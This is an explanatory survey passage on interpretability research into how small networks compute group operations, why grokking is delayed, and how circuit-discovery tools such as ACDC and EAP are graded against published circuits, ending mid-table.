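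A representation assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. The sign representation of S5 assigns 1 to even shuffles and −1 to odd ones. If three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each shuffle is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. Placing five cards at equal distances from one another takes four dimensions, so their shuffles are described by 4 × 4 matrices, which form the standard representation of S5. Representations that contain no smaller one are irreducible, and S5 has seven of them. For modular addition, the useful irreducible representations are rotations of a circle, one for each frequency.

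### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the modular addition algorithm is a special case of a general one. For a representation ρ, the network would combine *a* and *b* as follows:

1. Convert *a* and *b* into the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(*ab*).
3. Score each possible answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the inverse of *c*.

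If *c* is the correct answer, the matrix in the last step is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the score that Nanda and colleagues found.

Their main network has no attention. It converts the two shuffles into vectors, passes both to a single layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and outputs a logit for each of the 120 shuffles in S5. It trained on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs. Chughtai and colleagues gave four lines of evidence that it uses the algorithm:

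- The traces for the sign and standard representations explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits.
- These two representations account for almost all the variance in the input weights, with 7% for sign and 93% for standard.
- The neurons contain the entries of ρ(*ab*). For the standard representation, these explain only 11% of the variance in the relevant neurons, but removing them raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55. Guessing at random gives 4.79.
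- Removing what the algorithm does not predict did no harm. Replacing the neurons' activations with the predicted matrix entries even lowered the loss by 70%.

The second step, multiplying the matrices, is the weak point. A neuron adds its inputs and applies a ReLU. Chughtai and colleagues worked out explicitly how this could multiply matrices for one-dimensional representations such as sign, whose matrices are single numbers. They did not do this for higher-dimensional representations.

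They found the same general algorithm across seven groups, in networks with and without attention, but the choice of representations varied between training runs. They called this weak universality. They could not explain why networks learned the standard representation much more often than standard-sign, even though both use 4 × 4 matrices.

### Where does the fifth card go?

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network on S5 and on S6, the shuffles of six cards. They noticed that the neurons' inputs to the ReLU took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to one coset of some subgroup.

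In one of their examples, a neuron helps determine whether two shuffles together move the card in position 5 to position 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to position *j*, and the second fills position 1 with whatever card is in position *k*. The card reaches position 1 only if *j* and *k* are equal. The neuron adds one number for each shuffle:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
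| Number for the first shuffle, if *j* is this position | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for the second shuffle, if *k* is this position | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is 2(*j* − *k*), which is zero exactly when the card reaches position 1. The ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so a partner neuron with the signs reversed fires in those cases. If either neuron fires, the card is not in position 1, and the output weights favour the answers that put it elsewhere. There are 25 combinations of a starting position and a final position, and together they identify the shuffle without any neuron having to multiply.

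Stander and colleagues then re-examined the four lines of evidence and found that most of it fits the coset account equally well. For the standard representation, the trace in the last step equals the number of cards that *ab* and *c* put in the same place, minus 1. The right answer gets 5 − 1 = 4, and an answer with two cards swapped gets 3 − 1 = 2. A network that counts agreements therefore produces the same pattern of logits as one that multiplies matrices. Weights that are constant on cosets also contain only certain representations, and ablating the relevant weights hurts performance under either account.

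Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except for the sign representation. Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the entries of ρ(*ab*) from the activations almost exactly. But for the standard representation, these entries only record, in different coordinates, where the permutation *ab* sends each element, so a network could contain them without having multiplied two matrices.

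Stander and colleagues also had evidence that favoured cosets. They removed all the neurons that were not concentrated on cosets from 128 networks trained on S5, and accuracy did not change in 126 of them. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation was about zero for neurons that shared a type of subgroup, and often a representation, but not a coset.

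Finally, they intervened on the networks. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both contributions left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which treats 2 and −2 alike, lowered the loss. These results are expected if the neurons test whether a sum is zero.

### What both accounts had missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated these interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups that could provide useful cosets, only approximate ones. The effects still went in the same direction. Reversing one sign reduced accuracy to 0%, reversing both left it at 99.7%, and taking the absolute value lowered the loss. Although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, results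 consistent with it were therefore only weak evidence for it.

Wu and colleagues found that the neurons in S5 networks fit both earlier descriptions. Each neuron uses a single representation and is nearly constant on cosets. Neither description had explained how the neurons work together. In many networks, they form what Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set circuit, named after a set of points that the representation's matrices permute. For the standard representation, these are the five evenly spaced points, one for each card position.

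A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of points, so there are 25. In terms of the card example, two things hold for all of them:

- They share one list of numbers, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The list comes from measuring how far each of the five points lies along one common direction.
- When a neuron fires, it lowers the score of every answer that moves its card to its position by four units, and raises every other score by one unit.

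A neuron fires only when its sum is positive. The neurons that would lower the right answer's score always have sums of zero, so they never fire. If the five numbers are all different, every wrong answer moves at least one card to the wrong place in a way that makes a neuron fire and lower that answer's score. The right answer therefore always scores highest. Its lead over any other answer depends only on how the two answers differ, not on which shuffles the network received.

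This account also explains two earlier puzzles. The smallest set of points for the standard-sign representation has 10 instead of 5, so a full circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25. It makes sense that the 25-neuron circuit appears more often in a network with 128 neurons. The absolute value helps because, over a full set of pairs, it has the same effect as doubling the neurons' activations, which makes an already accurate network more confident.

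### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A network this small makes it easy to check accuracy by brute force, by trying all 14,400 pairs. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less computation. Wu and colleagues used this idea, which Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024 as a compact proof, to compare explanations. Their program works in four steps:

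1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much of that lead the real network could lose, given how far its weights are from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss.

For example, if the lead is 10 and the real network can lose at most 4 of it, it must answer correctly. If it could lose up to 12, the answer may still be right but is not guaranteed. An incorrect explanation makes the possible loss so large that the guarantee is useless, but it cannot make the guarantee false, because the third step uses the real weights.

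The ρ-set account saves time mainly in the second step, where the program has to run the idealised network only once because the lead is the same for every pair of inputs. With *m* neurons and *N* elements in the group, the total work grows as *mN*², compared with *mN*³ for brute force. For S5, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, while brute force took 2.20 seconds.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Their true average accuracy was 100%, but the guarantees fell into two groups, with few in between:

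| Networks | Fit the ρ-set account on inspection | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Yes | At least 95% |
| 10 | Yes | Below 95% |
| 45 | No | About 0% |

A similar program based on cosets could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. The coset account specifies when a neuron's inputs should cancel but not how large they should be otherwise, so the program had to use the worst case. Wu and colleagues got no useful guarantee from the representation account either, because it treats the ReLU step as a black box.

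This does not refute either account. Wu and colleagues warn that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the program may have set the guarantee too low. So the ten networks in the middle row may still work as the ρ-set account describes.

There is better evidence that the remaining 45 networks work differently. In some, the neurons do not share one list of numbers, and these networks tend to have higher losses and larger weights, as if training had stopped at a poor solution. In others, some pairs of points have no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as Yip and colleagues' networks approximate an integral. Both kinds answer almost everything correctly, and no one has fully explained how. All of these networks still satisfy both earlier descriptions, so a researcher who checked only for representations or cosets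 would have concluded that they were understood.

The 0.75 seconds does not include the time needed to find the explanation. To find it, Wu and colleagues ran a clustering step several times and kept the version with the best guarantee. They also failed to get meaningful guarantees for the networks' loss, which depends on confidence as well as accuracy. The ρ-set account also does worse on other groups. It did not fit 48% of networks trained on S4 (the shuffles of four cards) or 78% of those trained on A5 (the even shuffles of five cards).

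In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, whatever the finite group. Within that representation, the neuron's input and output weights line up in a simple pattern close to the one Wu and colleagues had measured. The proof assumes that neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, and that the network trains on every possible pair. It supports the representation account of what individual neurons learn. However, He and colleagues prove how the neurons combine to produce the right answer only for groups in which the order of the elements does not matter, so the theorem does not settle the question for S5.

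### Multiplication in a different order

Modular multiplication seemed at first to need a different kind of solution from addition. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on several operations modulo 97. The addition networks used a few frequencies, but the multiplication networks used all of them about equally. Furuta and colleagues did not try to work out the full algorithm.

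They had looked for waves across the numbers in their usual order, 0, 1, 2 and so on. Multiplication has a more natural order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number except 0, so each number has an exponent, its discrete logarithm:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 that gives it, modulo 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

To multiply two numbers, we add their exponents modulo 6. For 4 × 5, the exponents are also 4 and 5, and their sum, 9, is 3 modulo 6. The number with exponent 3 is 6, which is also the remainder when 4 × 5 = 20 is divided by 7. Every prime modulus has a number whose powers give every nonzero remainder, as the powers of 3 do here, so multiplication without zero is addition with the numbers relabelled.

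In June 2026, Nguyen analysed one transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 in both orders.

| Measure | Usual order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the spectrum (0 = even, 1 = all in one frequency) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The network is the same in both columns, so the "dense" spectrum came from the analyst's choice of coordinates. It is a standard result in number theory that a complete wave in the order of exponents spreads evenly over all the nonzero frequencies in the usual order. Four sharp peaks in the exponent order can therefore look like a flat line in the usual order.

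One of Furuta and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They took a transformer trained on addition, froze its attention and MLP layers, and retrained only the weights that translate numbers into vectors and back. This transformer learned multiplication faster than a new network did. When they instead froze the addition network's input vectors, multiplication became harder to learn. We would expect both results if the two tasks share an algorithm but need different labels for the numbers.

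Before Nguyen, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) reordered the weights of a two-layer network trained on multiplication modulo 97 by discrete logarithm and found periodic neurons. Nguyen presents the reordering as new and writes that earlier work missed it by using the usual order, which is true of Furuta and colleagues but not of Doshi, He and colleagues. Nguyen's contribution was to show this periodicity in a transformer with ReLU neurons and to compare the two orders directly.

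Nguyen found similarly sparse spectra for ten primes, and in about 80% of training runs with the modulus 113; the remaining runs are unexplained. The name he chose, the "Discrete-Log Clock", also goes further than the evidence. The measurements show that the neurons respond to waves in the exponents, but not whether the network uses a Clock or a Pizza, so the dispute about addition also applies to multiplication.

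### When some numbers have no inverse

Nguyen left out zero because nothing undoes multiplication by zero. If the modulus is not prime, other numbers cause the same problem. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12, so 3 has no inverse. The nonzero numbers then no longer form a group, and the last step of Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm fails because it needs the inverse of every possible answer.

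Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, using transformers trained on multiplication modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They sorted the numbers into eight classes according to the largest factor each shares with 165. Each class is a group under multiplication modulo 165. Modulo 15, for example, the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form such a class. The number 6 plays the role of 1, since 6 × 3 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 3. The inverse of 12 is 3, since 12 × 3 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 6.

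Chen and colleagues proposed that the network first identifies the class of the answer and then uses waves within that class to choose a number. When they reordered the input vectors by class, a small share of the available frequencies accounted for over 94% of the variance in every class large enough to test. They also report that the waves within classes explain a large part of the logits. They offer hypotheses about the input vectors, the attention and the logits, but not about how the MLP combines two numbers, which is the step the three teams working on S5 had disagreed about.

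## How has the explanation of grokking changed?

The dispute over Clocks and Pizzas is about what the finished network computes. Grokking also raises the question of why the network starts to get unseen examples right so long after it has fitted its training examples. In 2023, the leading accounts held that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, slowly replaces memorised answers with a general method. Later experiments produced grokking without weight decay, and even while the weights grew. Weight decay now looks like the most reliable of several ways to end the delay, but no single account covers every case.

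### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues suspected that the network makes gradual progress before the sudden jump. Throughout training, they tracked two progress measures, which are quantities that should change smoothly before the jump. To compute both measures, they first wrote the logits as a sum of waves in a and b.

Restricted loss is the network's loss when we keep only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five frequencies that the finished network uses. It is low if these waves alone give the right answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when we remove only those frequencies. It is low if the network can answer those questions by other means, such as memorisation.

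| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training data) | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network builds its general method during the second phase, circuit formation, before its test loss improves. Once that method works, the memorised part only adds to the size of the weights, so weight decay removes it during cleanup and the test loss drops. Consistent with this account, the sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. The networks also took longer to grok with less weight decay, and did not grok without some form of regularisation (a technique that discourages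 overfitting).

The phases partly overlap. Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, so the general method is still improving when the jump happens. Nanda and colleagues also point out that their measures do not predict when the jump will come.

### Why weight decay might favour the general method

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, gave a reason for the switch. Weight decay favours mechanisms they call efficient, which produce large logits from weights with a small norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). A lookup table must store something new for every training example, but a method for adding numbers does not. There should therefore be a critical number of training examples above which the general method is more efficient. If the network also learns that method more slowly than the lookup table, the result is grokking.

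To check the idea, they trained networks that had only one of the two mechanisms. For pure memorisation, they used random labels. For the general method, they used large datasets and checked that the expected waves made up over 95% of the size of the logits. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same logit, but the networks using the general method did not.

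The theory also predicted two new phenomena. In "ungrokking", a network that has already grokked continues training on a small part of the data and should go back to memorising. Its test accuracy did fall to almost zero, at nearly the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay, as predicted. In "semi-grokking", the two mechanisms are about equally efficient and the network ends up with a mixture. This was much harder to produce. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six clearly ended with middling accuracy.

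These predictions make the account unusually well supported for networks trained with weight decay, but it does not explain why networks learn the general method more slowly. Varma and colleagues also call it incomplete because others had already seen grokking without weight decay. They guess that gradient descent itself similarly favors efficient solutions.

### Grokking while the weights grow

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, put the delay down to late feature learning. A network in "lazy" training behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights w₀:

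f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

In "lazy" training, the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how the network combines them. This can be enough to fit the training examples but not to answer new ones. In "rich" training, the features themselves change. On this view, a network groks if its training starts lazy and later becomes rich.

Their counterexample to the weight decay accounts is an MLP that adds numbers modulo 23, trained on 90% of the pairs with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The test loss still fell late, and the weight norm rose during training.

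They could also control the delay. Multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes the network lazier, because tiny changes to the weights are then enough to fit the data. When they reduced this constant in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, the delay almost vanished. They think earlier researchers linked grokking to large initial weights because large weights also make a network lazy.

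The MLP shows that grokking does not require a falling norm, but weight decay may still have mattered in the original transformer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it may help push a network out of the lazy regime.

### When the computer rounds the loss to zero

Once a network gets every training question right, it can lower its loss by scaling up all its logits, which makes it more confident without changing its answers. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that training updates after this point mostly scale the logits, which delays useful learning.

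Learning can also stop altogether. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by computing e^logit for each answer and dividing by the total. If the right answer's logit leads another by 17, the other answer's term is e^−17, or 0.00000004, times as large, and adding it to the total in 32-bit arithmetic changes nothing. When this happens to all the wrong answers, the loss on that example is exactly zero, and so is the gradient that would raise the right answer's logit. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

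They tested the idea without weight decay, mainly on addition modulo 113. Test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began, which happened later with 64-bit arithmetic. They then replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks that had been stuck at chance now grokked, again with a rising weight norm. Removing the part of each update that only rescales the weights eliminated the delay, and one transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction within 400 steps.

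The delay also depends on how the input numbers are encoded. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own separate input, training and test accuracy rose together.

This account explains why weight decay is so effective, since weight decay counteracts the growth of the weights. It also explains why the MLP that Kumar and colleagues trained did not need weight decay, since its squared-error loss penalises logits that are too large. But networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalise in the same setting, so keeping logits from growing too large is not always enough.

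### How long does the delay last?

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived a formula for the delay under weight decay. Up to a constant factor,

delay ≈ (1/γ) × log(squared norm after memorising ÷ squared norm after generalising)

Here γ is the rate at which the weights shrink per step, which for plain gradient descent is the learning rate times the weight decay. If the ratio is 10 and γ is 0.001, the formula gives about 2,300 steps, and doubling the weight decay halves the number of steps.

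Across 293 runs, the delay scaled with weight decay (R² = 0.97) and learning rate (R² = 0.92) much as predicted. Forecasts made at the moment of memorisation were off by 34.6% on average. The theory also fits the results on another task, sparse parity, where the norm ended higher than at memorisation and none of 15 runs had a delay. However, the proof treats the network as nearly linear. The condition that guarantees this requires a width far above 2,000, and the networks had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues rely instead on how closely the norm followed an exponential curve.

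Other measurements support parts of the formula. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width all grokked at a similar norm, with a spread of about 15%. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), how fast the norm fell predicted when a network would grok, but the norm at memorisation did not.

If large vectors prolong memorisation, a network that cannot form them should generalise at once. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, fixed the length of the residual stream's vectors and limited the size of the logits. Training and test accuracy then rose together on modular addition, but the same constraint failed completely on S5, the group of shuffles of five cards. Giving all tokens equal attention also removed the delay on addition. That second result undermines one of Yildirim's explanations,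 that the Pizza is a memorisation-heavy solution that holds networks back, because the Pizza was discovered in networks with equal attention.

Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, separated the effects of fixed-length vectors, weight decay and normalised output weights in an experiment that was part of a set of 960 runs. With weight decay and normalised output weights, fixing the vectors' length cut the average time to reach 95% test accuracy from 24,680 epochs to 660. Without either of them, no network with fixed-length vectors reached that accuracy within 50,000 epochs. Some networks without fixed-length vectors did generalise, so the constraint is neither necessary nor sufficient. Fixing the length also changes the size of the outputs, so the experiment cannot show whether geometry or output size causes the speed-up.

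### Competition inside each neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, from February 2026, explains why a neuron in a two-layer network ends up with one particular frequency, which none of the accounts above does. A neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. A frequency grows faster the stronger it already is and the closer its output phase is to double its input phase. Yip and colleagues had already found this phase relation in trained networks. A small early lead therefore widens quickly, and one frequency comes to dominate. The paper proves this for small starting weights and neurons that square their inputs.

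The network then adds up the neurons' outputs to score each possible answer, and most of the noise cancels if the neurons cover every frequency with evenly spread phases. For neurons that square their inputs, the total score for a + b peaks at the right answer, with two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer is 8 and the false peaks are at 6 and 10.

Most of these experiments trained on the complete addition table, so there was no delay to explain. In a separate run with 75% of the table, the network memorised first and then generalised in two stages. In the first stage, weight decay removed the losing frequencies and the test loss fell sharply, although the weight norm was still growing. Weight decay became the dominant force only after about 10,000 steps. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the weights were already shrinking well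 before the jump. The delay in the newer run is also milder than it looks, because the network treats a + b and b + a identically and about three-quarters of the test questions have their mirror image in the training set.

### An algorithm hidden in a network that fails

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, from March 2026, found signs of the final algorithm before test accuracy jumped. It trained MLPs with 256 neurons to add modulo 97, sometimes with up to 30% of the training labels deliberately wrong. Networks trained with 30% wrong labels got 0.40% of unseen questions right, less than the 1% expected from guessing.

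The study then rebuilt these networks by replacing all of each neuron's weights with ideal waves. The waves kept the neuron's strongest frequency and the phases of its weights for a, b and the output. The rebuilt networks were 95.8% accurate, and a control with random weights ruled out the possibility that the procedure itself produced this accuracy. Rebuilding also gave substantial accuracy for networks saved as soon as they had fitted their training data, when their own test accuracy was near zero.

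This can be consistent with the three phases, in which the network does not yet use its final frequencies at the end of memorisation, because the two tests measure different things. Restricted loss measures how well the network's own outputs perform at those frequencies. Rebuilding gives every neuron's wave the same strength, so it can produce a working algorithm even from waves that are weak in the original network. The information was in the weights early on, but the network may not have been using it.

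The input weights were also closer to square waves than to the smooth waves in earlier accounts, with most weights near one of two values. The type of neuron may explain this. In hand-built networks with 64 ReLU neurons, square-wave input weights gave 44% accuracy and cosine weights 37%. With neurons that square their inputs, cosine weights gave 96% and square-wave weights 80%.

### A neuron that never settles on a frequency

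In August 2026, Memana proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that training does not always drive a neuron to a single frequency. The proof covers a network with only one ReLU neuron, trained on the whole addition table without weight decay.

In the main construction, the neuron starts out active for one pair of numbers. Training lowers its input for that pair until the neuron is inactive for every pair and stops learning. Its weights are spread evenly over all frequencies, so with a modulus of 113 each frequency has 1.8% of the total. In another construction, the neuron stays active but memorises a single entry of the table.

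Both outcomes have a probability above zero with random starting weights, but Memana does not show that they are common. A random neuron is active for about half the pairs on average, so the main construction's starting point is very unusual. The result rules out the general claim that learning modular addition by gradient descent *must* produce single-frequency neurons. It doesn't contradict the February proof, which assumes squared inputs and small starting weights. It also doesn't cover networks with many neurons or Adam, the type of optimiser most grokking experiments use.

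### Which explanations compete?

Most of these accounts are compatible because they explain different parts of the process. Lazy training explains why the general method starts late, and softmax collapse explains why some networks never reach it. Efficiency explains which mechanism the network ends up using when weight decay is present, and the delay law explains how long this takes. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines two of these accounts in one model, in which a network quickly reaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards solutions with a smaller norm. The work on single neurons is about which features a network learns, which is a separate question from the delay.

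Researchers disagree about whether a falling weight norm causes the jump. A falling norm cannot be a general requirement, since Kumar et al. and Prieto et al. both saw grokking with a rising norm. Truong et al. prove that the norm has to fall, but only for training with regularisation. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) acknowledges that the norm may not be the cause in every case.

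Grokking does not always require feature learning either. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that a delay can occur in ridge regression, a linear model with fixed features. In that model, weaker weight decay delays good predictions on new data. Because the same delayed curve can have different causes, an explanation that holds for one network need not hold for another.

### Do the progress measures survive a new description of the circuit?

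Restricted and excluded loss remain largely valid because they depend on the logits and the final frequencies, not on how the network computes the logits. Clocks and Pizzas both produce logits containing waves in a + b. A falling restricted loss therefore shows that a solution of this general kind is growing, but not that the network is learning to multiply sines and cosines.

Restricted loss would make a Pizza network look better than it is. Keeping only waves in a + b replaces the Pizza's extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, with its average, about 0.64. The hardest pairs, which lie on opposite sides of the circle, then look as easy as the rest.

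A bigger problem arises in networks that use every frequency, as some MLPs do. Keeping the waves in a + b at all frequencies is the same as averaging the logits over all pairs with the same sum. Suppose a lookup table is right on the 30% of pairs it has memorised and random on the rest. After averaging, the memorised pairs all raise the right answer's logit and the random errors mostly cancel, so pure memorisation would look like a general method. The original network avoids most of this problem because it uses only five of 56 frequencies.

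Measures that describe individual neurons depend more on the details. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tracks how close each neuron's output phase is to double its input phase, and how strongly each neuron concentrates on one frequency. The phase measure would need changing for networks in which a and b have separate phases. The concentration measure would never reach its maximum for square waves, since even a perfect one has only about 81% of its energy at its main frequency. The division of computation among neurons can also change while the algorithm stays the same. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), spreading out the outgoing weights of a circuit that had already grokked did not change test accuracy.

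Other tasks need new measures. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) warns that its wave-based measure does not suit S5, which would require irreducible representations. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) offers measures that need no knowledge of the task, but they reveal less about which algorithm is forming.

Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training. Restricted loss can therefore show when the final solution grew, but it would miss a different method that the network used temporarily.

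## What goes wrong when tools are graded against a published circuit?

Grading a tool by its overlap with a published circuit measures how well it agrees with the people who described that circuit. If they missed an attention head, a tool is penalised for finding it. Faithfulness scores avoid this problem, but they sometimes favour the worse of two circuits. A newer problem is that an AI agent's language model may have read about the published circuit during training.

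### Two ways to search for a circuit

ACDC, the search algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes edges one at a time:

1. Start with the whole network and go to its output.
2. Take each edge that leads into the output. Replace its signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt, such as one with unrelated names.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output probabilities from the full model's, using the KL divergence. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
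4. Repeat this for each earlier component until the search reaches the input.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The search runs the model separately for every edge it tests, and searches of GPT-2 small that kept more than a tenth of its edges sometimes took several hours.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effects of all the edges at once. For each edge they calculated

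estimated effect = (corrupted signal − clean signal) · gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the signal changes. If the signal rises by 0.2 and the logit difference falls by 3 per unit, the estimated effect is −0.6. Estimating the effects of all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. The method, called edge attribution patching (EAP), then keeps the edges with the largest effects in either direction.

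The formula assumes that the output changes in a straight line between the clean and the corrupted signal. Syed and colleagues checked this on the Docstring task, where the model is small enough to patch each edge directly. The estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large. EAP-IG, a later version, averages the gradient over several points along the line.

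### How overlap becomes a grade

For each threshold, Conmy and colleagues measured the share of the published circuit's edges that the tool found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting one against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is the tool's grade. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect tool scores 1.

They compared ACDC with adapted versions of two older methods. Subnetwork Probing learns which parts to keep, and HISP ranks parts by a gradient formula almost identical to attribution patching. The table shows the methods' grades on the edges of the IOI circuit.

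| What the search tries to preserve | Replacement signal | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Corrupted prompt | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Logit difference | Corrupted prompt | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Output probabilities | Zero | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Logit difference | Zero | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

ACDC ranks first in the top row and last in the second, although both rows use the same model and the same published circuit. Whether ACDC recovers the IOI circuit therefore depends on the settings.

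Grading can also make a tool's circuit look more accurate than it is, because the published circuit contains only a small share of the model's edges. If a tool finds 80% of the published circuit's 1,041 edges and wrongly includes 5% of the model's other edges, both rates sound good, but the tool has returned about 830 right edges and 1,550 wrong ones.

Syed and colleagues graded EAP in the same way on the IOI, Docstring and greater-than tasks. It had the largest area on two of the three, and they called it surprising that an approximation beat the method that measures effects directly. Rough estimates may be good enough to rank edges correctly. But EAP could equally have scored well because it happened to share more of the human researchers' choices, including the mistaken ones. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that human-found circuits are imperfect and say that this adds noise to the measurement.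 I expect it also adds bias, since some of the known omissions are systematic.

### Eight wrong heads, or three

If a tool returned 30 heads for IOI, and 22 of them were among the 26 in the published circuit, its precision, the share of its heads that are in the published circuit, would be 22/30, or 73%. Its recall, the share of the published circuit's heads that it found, would be 22/26, or 85%.

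If later experiments show that five of the tool's eight "wrong" heads do matter, the key grows to 31 heads, and the tool has found 27 of them. A second tool that returns the original list has found 26.

| | Precision, old key | Recall, old key | Precision, new key | Recall, new key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool with 30 heads | 73% | 85% | 90% | 87% |
| Copy of the published 26 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% |

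Neither tool has changed. The first was right about five heads all along, and the old key counted each one as a mistake.

Correcting the Docstring circuit raises ACDC's score on it. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the docstring task and got six heads. Five were among the eight in the circuit that its discoverers had tested by hand, which gives 83% precision and 63% recall. The sixth was head 1.0, which the discoverers later added to their circuit because it improved performance. Two of the three heads that ACDC had missed, 0.2 and 0.4, turned out not to matter on these prompts. The corrected circuit has seven heads, and measured against it, the same ACDC output has 100% precision and 86% recall.

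For IOI it is harder to tell discoveries from errors. In one ACDC run, all nine heads it found were in the published circuit, so precision was perfect, but recall was only 35%. The negative name movers were among the missing heads. When the search was set to preserve the logit difference, it missed them at every threshold, because removing them *raises* the logit difference. When it was set to preserve the output probabilities, it found them at a very low threshold, along with several heads that the 2022 paper does not mention, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Those two are graded as false positives, but the grade cannot show whether they are errors or discoveries.

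Conmy and colleagues warned at the time that the published circuits probably include unnecessary edges and leave out more important ones, and that their "ground-truth" was therefore "not 100% reliable".

Conmy and colleagues also had to fill in part of the IOI answer key themselves, because the 2022 paper draws its circuit as a diagram of connected classes, not a list of edges. They joined every head in one class to every head in the next, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. Many of the 1,041 edges were therefore included because two classes are connected, without anyone having tested the individual edge. As a result, a tool loses recall when it correctly leaves out a useless edge from this list.

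### A perfect score with none of the listed heads

In July 2026, Seth and colleagues used their CircuitKIT library to run six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. They tested each circuit's faithfulness in two ways and compared each method's 15 highest-ranked nodes with a list of 15 "canonical" heads.

| Method | Patching | Ablation | Canonical heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 of 15 |
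| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 of 15 |
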